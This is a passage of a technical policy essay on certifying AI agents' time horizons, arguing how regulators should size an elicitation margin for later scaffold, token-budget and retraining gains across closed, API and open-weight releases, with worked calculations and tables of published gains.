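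The solution is to divide the margin into two parts. The first would cover known techniques and shrink as the developer provides evidence of thorough elicitation, such as a record of attempted improvements that failed. Without such evidence, the regulator would assume a large gap. This would give developers a reason to test thoroughly, though outside evaluators would need to check that the failed attempts were serious. The second part would cover future techniques, which even careful testing cannot reveal, and would be the same for all developers that offer the same kind of access.

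**Test tasks are tidier than real work.** A measured horizon may already overstate how much useful work an agent can do alone, so a margin might seem unnecessary. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail in a real product, where it must handle specialized data, guardrails and long exchanges with users.

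But the two errors would cancel only by luck. Some dangerous work is tidy. An attacker who breaks into a computer network usually knows whether the attack worked and can try again with a better scaffold. The objection is stronger for messy work, such as running an organization. The regulator should deal with it by setting a higher limit for that kind of work or by testing on messier tasks, rather than by dropping the margin, which also protects against tidy kinds of misuse.

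### Alternatives to a margin

A regulator could limit a certificate to a stated configuration. This works if the provider controls the configuration and somebody can detect changes to it. The provider can also ask for a broader certificate at the start. Schnurr explains that under the AI Act, the scope of the first assessment affects which later changes require reassessment. A provider that expects to raise its token budget from 8 million to 32 million could have the system tested at both budgets and keep its certificate after the increase.

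An expiry date limits how long new techniques can accumulate. The European Commission's chapter similarly requires developers to update their safety reports at least every six months, but only for their most capable models and with several exemptions. Horizon certificates for older models would need to expire too, because those models can still gain from a scaffold that someone else invents.

A regulator could require a retest between scheduled tests whenever someone reports a new scaffold or a large gain. The Commission's chapter requires an update if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what a model can do. Developers must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their safety argument.

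A horizon certificate could state such a condition as a number. A model with an upper bound of 15 hours has room for a 1.6-fold gain under a 24-hour limit, so the regulator might order a retest once anyone reports a 1.3-fold gain on a similar model. But companies and attackers may keep their best scaffolds secret, so these gains might go unreported.

A retest can also mislead if the tasks have changed, as they did when METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon for Time Horizon 1.1. Evaluators should rerun the original configuration on the new tasks so they don't mistake a change in the test for a gain from elicitation.

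Testing at higher budgets removes some of the gap before the regulator issues a certificate, but a larger budget doesn't guarantee a better configuration. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the three-program scaffold had four times the token allowance of a single attempt, yet across the five models it turned 18 failures into successes and 61 successes into failures. The test suite may also be too easy to measure the benefit of a larger budget. AISI's cybersecurity suite is now too easy in this way for Claude Mythos Preview and, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, for GPT-5.5.

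Finally, the regulator could set a lower limit instead of a margin. This is simpler, since nobody has to argue about how thoroughly each developer tested. But a single limit low enough for open-weight models would needlessly exclude many locked products.

A limit can also turn out to be set at the wrong level. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change its alert threshold if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. A regulator that lowered its limit would have to decide what to do about certificates it had already issued.

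### Three cases

The same model could need a different certificate for each way of releasing it.

| Measure | Closed product with a locked scaffold | Model offered through an interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify only a stated configuration | Yes | Only for products that customers build on it | No, users can change anything |
| Expiry date | Useful | Useful | Can't remove existing copies |
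| Retest after a new scaffold or gain | When the provider changes the product | When anyone reports a large gain | Gives a warning but can't undo the release |
| Test at higher budgets | Up to the product's own cap | Up to what customers can afford | Up to what users may afford in later years |
| Lower limit | Too strict | Possible instead of a margin | Possible instead of a margin |
| Elicitation margin | Little or none | Enough to last until the next test takes effect | Enough to last as long as people might misuse the model |

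A coding assistant may let customers type requests and upload files but not change its scaffold, tools or token budget. If the upper bound on its time horizon is 15 hours, it should pass a 24-hour limit without a margin. If the company later replaces the scaffold or the underlying model, the assistant needs a new test, unless the first one covered the change.

Customers can still improve the product's performance somewhat. They can write better prompts, or write a program that sends requests automatically and feeds the answers back in, which amounts to a new scaffold around the old one. The product may also remember earlier sessions, and Singapore AISI recommends reproducing this memory in tests because past interactions can influence what a system does. An evaluator should therefore test the product with expert prompts, a well-filled memory and an outside program sending it requests. If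 the provider can't limit automated use, the scaffold isn't really locked, and the product should be grouped with models offered through an interface.

Connecting the assistant to other AI systems can also cause problems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. Updating the first system can make the second perform worse, even though the second hasn't changed. Similarly, a customer could connect a certified assistant to a better planning system and create a combined agent that nobody has tested, so the certificate should cover only the assistant.

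The certificate also assumes that the weights stay secure. METR (2024) gave the risk of theft as one reason for a safety margin, but adding a full margin to every locked product would remove most of the benefit of locking it. It makes more sense to require good security and treat a theft as grounds for an emergency review.

When a provider offers a model to developers through an interface, customers build their own scaffolds, so the certificate has to cover the model itself and include a margin. The provider can still restrict access later, so the margin only has to cover gains found before the regulator can retest the model and act on the result. If the regulator requires a test every six months and needs up to two months to complete it and act, the margin has to cover about eight months of new techniques.

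The monitoring that Davidson and colleagues suggest could also reduce the margin a provider needs. For a horizon certificate, the most useful evidence would probably come from customers who run the longest and most expensive jobs. The provider can see these customers' prompts and the model's answers, but may not see everything their scaffolds do with them.

A customer that builds a much stronger agent could also need its own system certificate. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes legally responsible as its provider. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case, AlienChat, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court held them at fault rather than the underlying model's developer because components of their application had drawn out the behavior.

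Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later change against. A horizon certificate could provide one by stating the best configuration the evaluators found and its measured horizon. Customers whose agents stay below that horizon would not need their own test. A small company might not know how its agent compares, though, so the provider or the regulator would have to offer a cheap screening test.

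An open-weight model needs the largest margin because the regulator has the least control over it. An expired certificate might stop official downloads, but people would keep the copies they already had, so the repeated tests that Redwood Research recommends would come too late.

How long the margin has to last is debatable. Newer open models may soon overtake the certified one, and a better scaffold for the certified model would then add little danger. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If open models keep improving this quickly, a margin covering a year or two of new techniques might be enough.

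This argument depends on other developers being free to release stronger models. If the horizon limit applied to all of them and they complied, models just below the limit would remain the best available, and people would keep improving them for years. A limit that developers followed would therefore need a larger margin for open-weight models than one that many developers ignored.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by offering the model through an interface before releasing its weights. The European Commission's chapter lists delaying the release of a model's weights as one possible safety measure. During a six-month delay, outside developers would try many scaffolds, and the regulator could see how much they gained before making a decision it couldn't reverse. The delay wouldn't reveal what people could achieve by retraining the model, so the developer would have to test that separately.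 The margin would still have to cover training methods not yet invented.

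## How large should the margin be?

Documented gains from better set-ups range from nothing to about sevenfold, so no single margin suits every certificate. Much of the spread comes from how generous the first test was. For a thoroughly tested model of a familiar type, offered through an interface and retested within a year, a factor of about 1.5 to 2 looks defensible. A test with a tight token cap needs a much larger margin, and a model with published weights may need one too.

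### From scores to horizons

Many studies of elicitation report scores instead of horizons. To compare them, an evaluator has to convert each gain into the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one. METR's logistic curve provides a way to do this. On that curve, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) on a task of length t are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b(log2 h − log2 t)

Suppose a better scaffold raises the log-odds by the same amount d at every task length. The new horizon h′ is the length at which the log-odds are again zero, so log2 h′ = log2 h + d/b, and therefore

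h′ / h = 2^(d/b)

The slope b follows from R, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. At the 80% horizon the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386, so

b = 1.386 / log2 R

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives an equivalent relation, with a slope equal to b divided by 0.693.

In 2024, METR raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38% by working on its prompts, tools and reward model. The log-odds rose from −0.847 to −0.490, so d is 0.358. If R is 5, b is about 0.6 and the horizon becomes about 1.5 times as long. If R is 12, b is about 0.39 and the horizon becomes about 1.9 times as long. The increase is larger when the curve is flatter because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the same gain in log-odds extends the horizon further. The gain could have been anywhere from zero to roughly 16 points. At 16 points, the horizon would be 2.2 times as long if R is 5 and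 3.4 times as long if R is 12.

R is hard to estimate precisely. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones makes the success curve flatter than it is for a typical task. According to Zhao, an analysis by Jonas Moss found that allowing for these differences moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Scores are averages over tasks, so the conversion needs the flatter, average curve. Evaluators who can measure the horizon before and after a change should do that instead of using the conversion.

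Pooling tasks of different lengths causes another error. The formula applies to tasks of a single length, but 30% and 38% are averages over many lengths. A better scaffold mostly helps with tasks near the agent's horizon and makes little difference to tasks the agent almost always or almost never solves. The average score therefore rises less than the score on tasks near the horizon, and the formula underestimates the ratio.

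For example, if a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 17 hours and the slope is 0.6, an average score of 30% corresponds to a horizon of 6.6 minutes and 38% to 12.6 minutes. The ratio between these horizons is 1.9, not 1.5. The error is always an underestimate if the log-odds rise equally on every task.

Better elicitation often doesn't raise the 50% and 80% horizons equally. A larger token budget mainly helps with long tasks, so it can lengthen the 50% horizon a great deal while leaving the 80% horizon unchanged. A ratio measured at one success level may therefore be wrong for a limit set at another.

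### The documented gains

The table puts the main results in this common unit. Three of the ratios come from scores, and their lower figures assume an R of 5 and their higher figures an R of 12. The software results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). The DeepSeek result comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which replayed the model's runs on a set of hacking challenges as if they had stopped at $0.80. The model solved 76.1% of the challenges under that cap and 86.4% with the full $2.10.

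| Change | Measured by | Domain | Success level | Starting budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 from ReAct to Claude Code | METR | Software | 50% | 8 million tokens | About 1 |
| GPT-5 from Triframe to Codex | METR | Software | 50% | 16 million tokens | About 1 or less |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, 4 times the tokens | METR | Software | 50% | 8 million tokens | About 1 |
| GPT-4 with better prompts, tools and a reward model | METR | Mixed | Converted from scores | 500,000 tokens | 1.5–1.9 |
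| DeepSeek v4 Flash, 2.6 times the spending | *Beyond Success Rate* | Cybersecurity | Converted from scores | $0.80 | 2.2–3.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 times the tokens | Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder rewriting its own prompt and retrying | Wei and colleagues | Cybersecurity | Converted from scores | – | 3.7–7.5 |
| One recent model, 20 times the tokens | AISI | Cybersecurity | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 6 |
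| Current frontier, 20 times the tokens | AISI | Cybersecurity | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 7 |

The gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are left out because they are measured in training compute, which doesn't convert directly into time horizons.

Small ratios are hard to tell from noise. Changing the evaluation software alone raised or lowered some of METR's measured horizons by about a third, so a single later measurement that is 20% or 30% higher is weak evidence of a gain.

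### Why not use the average?

Six of the ratios in the table come from directly measured horizons. If we count METR's three as exactly 1, the geometric mean of the six is 2.3. A margin of that size would be too large for a test like METR's and far too small for one with AISI's cap.

The starting token budget explains much of the difference. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap artificially lowers success rates, so the sevenfold ratio mostly measures the effect of that deliberate restriction. An evaluator who already tests with 50 million tokens has no reason to add a sevenfold margin for them, because the test results already include the gain from the larger budget.

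On software tasks, the gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget beyond the largest in normal use and gained very little on the same two benchmarks.

Six ratios are also very few, and they aren't independent. AISI computed both of its ratios from the same tasks, counting unfinished runs as failures each time. All three large ratios are for cybersecurity.

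Selective publication could bias the average in either direction. Teams whose ideas for better scaffolds all fail may never write them up, although METR did publish its null results. Companies and attackers may also keep their best scaffolds private. The published ratios may therefore exaggerate the typical gain and still leave out the largest ones.

### Combining the margin with sampling error

A regulator would do better to combine the uncertainty in the measured time horizon with the uncertainty in the elicitation gain, and then take one upper bound. Multiplying the upper bound of the horizon's confidence interval by a pessimistic gain is too strict, because it assumes that an unluckily low measurement and an unusually large gain happen together.

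Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an estimated horizon of 4 hours, with a 95% interval from 2 to 8 hours, and that the limit is 10 hours. Relative to the estimate, the interval is about as wide as the one METR found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Suppose also that the elicitation gap is never below 1 and is below 4 in 95% of cases, with small gaps more common than large ones. An exponential distribution for the natural logarithm of the gap fits this description.

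1. **Sampling error.** On the natural-log scale, the interval extends 0.693 each way from the estimate. In a normal distribution that is 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation s is 0.354.
2. **Bound from sampling alone.** The one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate, or 4 × exp(1.645 × 0.354) = 7.2 hours.
3. **Gain.** An exponential variable with mean m exceeds x with probability exp(−x/m). This must equal 5% when x is ln 4, so m is 1.386 / 2.996 = 0.463. Half of all gains are then below 1.38.
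4. **Combination.** The best achievable horizon is the horizon in the tested set-up times the gain, so their logarithms add. If the two are independent, the chance that the sum is more than x above the logarithm of the estimate is very nearly exp(−x/m + s²/(2m²)) for large x. This equals 5% when x is 1.521, so the bound is 4 × exp(1.521) = 18.3 hours.

The model passes a 10-hour limit if the bound covers only sampling error, but fails if the bound also covers later gains. Multiplying the separate bounds for sampling error and later gains would give 7.2 × 4, or 28.6 hours with unrounded figures. Under these assumptions, the model has only a 2% chance of exceeding 28.6 hours, so a regulator that wanted 95% confidence would be requiring 98%. Multiplying the sampling bound by about 2.6 instead of 4 gives the correct 95% bound.

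The chance that some configuration gives this model a time horizon above 10 hours is about 18%. That is above the 5% that a regulator might accept for an open-weight model, but below the 29% it might accept if it could withdraw the certificate in time to prevent most of the harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain:

| Gain that 95% of cases stay below | Combined 95% bound | The two bounds multiplied | Factor to apply to the sampling bound |
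|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.6 hours | 10.7 hours | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10.3 hours | 14.3 hours | 1.4 |
| 3 | 14.2 hours | 21.5 hours | 2.0 |
| 4 | 18.3 hours | 28.6 hours | 2.6 |
| 7 | 30.8 hours | 50.1 hours | 4.3 |

The model passes only if the figure in the first column is below about 1.9. The exact shape of the distribution matters much less. If the logarithm of the gain followed the upper half of a bell curve, still with 95% of gains below 4, the bound would be 18.8 hours instead of 18.3.

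Adding tasks doesn't help much either. Four times as many unrelated task families would narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 5.7 hours, but the combined bound would fall only to about 16.5 hours. If better elicitation halved the assumed gain from 4 to 2 and the estimate stayed at 4 hours, the bound would fall to 10.3 hours. But the estimate would probably rise, because better elicitation turns part of the possible gain into measured horizon.

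### Four ways to set the size

The simplest method is a fixed factor. Everyone can see in advance what it requires, and a developer can't argue it down. A factor of 2 allows for a set-up that raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 64% if R is 5, or to about 60% if R is 12. The METR researcher doubted that a better-matched model and scaffold would more than double GPT-5's horizon, which gives some support for 2 as a ceiling on gains of that kind. But choosing a fixed factor means assuming a standard of testing, and 2 would be far too small for a test with AISI's token cap.

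**A quantile of past gains** would be more principled. The regulator would choose a factor larger than, say, 95% of the gains in earlier cases, but there aren't yet enough cases to do this. If the next gain comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it is larger than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With six cases, the next gain has a 14% chance of exceeding the largest so far. Reducing that to 5% would require 19 comparable cases, with similar access, starting budgets and types of model.

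Past ratios also contain sampling error, because each one compares two noisy measurements. Using them directly in a calculation like the one above would count sampling error twice. Running both set-ups on the same tasks removes much of this error, since an unusually easy suite then raises both horizons.

**Extrapolating the model's own capability curve** avoids relying on other models. Suppose the horizon grows in proportion to the token budget raised to a power e. AISI's two results then imply an e of about 0.60 and 0.65, Lyptus Research's implies about 0.76, and METR's result for Opus 4.5 implies a value close to zero. A regulator that used another model's exponent could easily choose the wrong one.

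Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours with 5 million tokens and 10 hours with 20 million, so its own exponent e is 0.16. If users can afford 80 million tokens when the certificate expires, the predicted horizon is 12.5 hours and the margin for tokens is 1.25. With AISI's exponent of 0.65, the margin would be about 2.5.

The extrapolation should use horizons, not success rates. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, but the same gain in points lengthens the horizon by different amounts depending on the starting rate. With R at 5, going from 50% to 55% makes the horizon about 1.3 times as long, while going from 90% to 95% makes it 2.4 times as long. Extending the success rate in a straight line would also eventually give a rate above 100%.

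Even when plotted in the right units, the curve may not be straight. In *When Agents Slow Down*, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then declined. An evaluator who extrapolates from runs with small token budgets that stop before the peak would therefore underestimate the gain from a larger budget, and one who extends a straight line from the peak would overestimate it. Until someone has tested such extrapolations on many models, an evaluator should make at least a few runs at the budget that matters.

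If the regulator starts from a cautious default factor and reduces it once extra tokens stop helping, the developer has a reason to pay for runs with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use a threshold of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, a model near 50% success gains only about 5% in horizon per tenfold increase if R is 5, and 7% if R is 12. A curve that is truly this flat needs almost no margin for tokens.

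It is hard to prove that a model's success rate has stopped rising with budget. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) address this statistically in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They run a model on the same tasks at increasing budgets, average the change in success from each budget to the next, and bootstrap a lower confidence bound on that average. If the lower bound isn't above zero, the evaluator has no firm evidence that the model is still improving.

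A certificate needs an upper bound on the gain from the next budget, because a small test can easily miss a gain. Suppose the average gain is 2 points, with a standard error of 4. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about −5 points, so a developer could report that it had found no significant improvement. But the upper bound is nearly 9 points. A gain that large would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long if success had been 50%. The regulator should therefore shrink the margin only when the upper bound is low.

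A flat curve also applies only to the scaffold that produced it. Li and colleagues forced agents to keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Performance usually improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some agents did worse from the start. They attribute this partly to the growing record of earlier steps, which interfered with answers the agents would otherwise have gotten right. The agents might have kept improving with a scaffold that summarized the record. A flat curve can therefore justify a smaller margin for extra tokens, but it gives little evidence of how much other scaffolds or further training would help.

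In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed evaluating models by plotting performance against compute, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use. Such a curve would give the part of the margin that covers tokens, but the rest has to come from judgment for now.

Combining the four methods is probably most practical. The regulator would set the factor for tokens from the model's own curve and multiply it by a fixed factor for other improvements. If the model has been tested thoroughly and users can't retrain it, about 1.5 seems reasonable for the fixed factor. METR's 2026 scaffold comparisons gave factors close to 1, and its older work on GPT-4 gave a gain of 1.5 to 1.9.

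Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published, but the evidence on how much this adds is mixed. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss implied a ratio of only about 1.2, while Wei and colleagues got a ratio of at least 3.7 from an older model. A regulator should ask how much agent training an open model has already had before choosing a factor. The first model of a new type should get a larger factor in any case, as the trouble with o1-preview suggests.

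### How long does the certificate last?

A certificate that lasts longer needs a larger margin because people have more time to find improvements and token prices have more time to fall. The doubling time of the time horizon, the best-known rate in the field, is the wrong rate for setting this margin because it includes gains from training new models.

It would also make margins far too large. AISI calculates that METR's 80% software horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, they grow more than 50-fold in two years. With a margin that large, a model would need a measured horizon of less than half an hour to pass a 24-hour limit.

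The growth rate also depends on the chosen period. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus Research's doubling times for cybersecurity as 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. Over two years, time horizons would grow 5.5-fold at the first rate and 18.5-fold at the second. These trends give at most a loose ceiling on the margin, because better set-ups for an old model are unlikely to add as much as several new model generations.

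The right rate would come from testing the same model every few months, on the same tasks, in the best set-up available at the time. No such series of tests seems to exist.

The effect of falling prices is the easiest part of the margin to calculate. With token prices halving every year, an exponent of 0.65 implies a horizon about 1.6 times as long after one year and 2.5 times as long after two, while an exponent of zero implies no gain.

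The timing of new techniques is more uncertain. Suppose the worked example's assumption that 95% of gains are below 4 applies to a two-year certificate. A model offered through an interface might need a margin that lasts only eight months, which would lower that figure. If the logarithm of the gain grows steadily with time, the eight-month figure is 4^(1/3), or 1.6, and the combined bound is 8.9 hours. If the logarithm grows with the square root of time, so that more of the gain comes early, the figure is 2.2 and the bound is 11.2 hours. The model would pass a 10-hour limit only in the first case.

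Gains from better elicitation seem more likely to come early than at a steady rate. Developers try the obvious scaffolds soon after a model comes out, and METR needed only four days to fix the worst problems with o1-preview. A regulator that shortens a certificate from two years to eight months should therefore reduce the margin by less than it would if gains came steadily. If testing took place several months after the model's release, the measurement would include some of the early gains.

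A margin for time shouldn't cover changes the developer makes to the model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI notes that capability estimates can change noticeably with later iterations of the same model, even without a new release. A certificate should name the exact version, and a new version under the same name should need its own test.

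### Does a multiplier mean the same thing at every length?

A margin of 2 turns 5 minutes into 10 and 20 hours into 40. These are equal steps on METR's chart, but they may not be equal improvements in ability. The October 2026 analysis in which Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes helps to compare them. The simpler version of their formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × f(log2 t)

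where a is the model's ability and f is a flexible curve, called a spline, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI and is the same for every model. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line.

The spline predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different curves were nearly the same.

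When f is curved, the effect of a given rise in log-odds on the horizon depends on where the model starts. If f is only a quarter as steep in one region as in another, a gain that makes the horizon 1.5 times as long in the steep region makes it 1.5^4, or about 5, times as long in the flat one. The one-quarter figure is only illustrative, but the flat stretch covers GPT-4, whose horizon Nguyen and Fithian put at 4 minutes. A scaffold that modestly improved GPT-4's success rate could have made its horizon several times as long. That multiplier would be wrong for a model with a ten-hour horizon.

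The evaluator should therefore carry past gains over from one model to another as changes in log-odds, taking d from the earlier case and converting it into hours with the curve around the new model's horizon. The conversion from 30% to 38% already works this way. The resulting ratios of 1.5 and 1.9 apply where f is close to a straight line, and they don't describe the change in GPT-4's own horizon.

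METR's published figures happen to reduce the problem. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates for frontier models to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line horizons therefore work well as a scale of ability, even where they are inaccurate as human times. On that scale, a multiplier of 2 represents about the same gain in ability at 5 minutes as at 10 hours. A regulator that uses METR's standard fit can apply one multiplier throughout the tested range, as long as it doesn't treat the hours as accurate human times. If it switches to the spline to get more accurate human times, it will need larger multipliers in the flat stretch.

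Nobody knows whether the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty holds beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed. A margin can raise a horizon from well within that range to beyond it, as when doubling 20 hours gives 40. A margin of 2 would be too small if difficulty levels off after about a day, and needlessly strict if difficulty rises more steeply.

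Before choosing a limit, a regulator could use the longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 to fit the spline and see how steep the curve is between the proposed limit and the horizon it considers dangerous. If the curve is flat there, moving the limit to a steeper part would work better than enlarging the margin, because even a slightly better prompt could move a model across a limit on a flat part.
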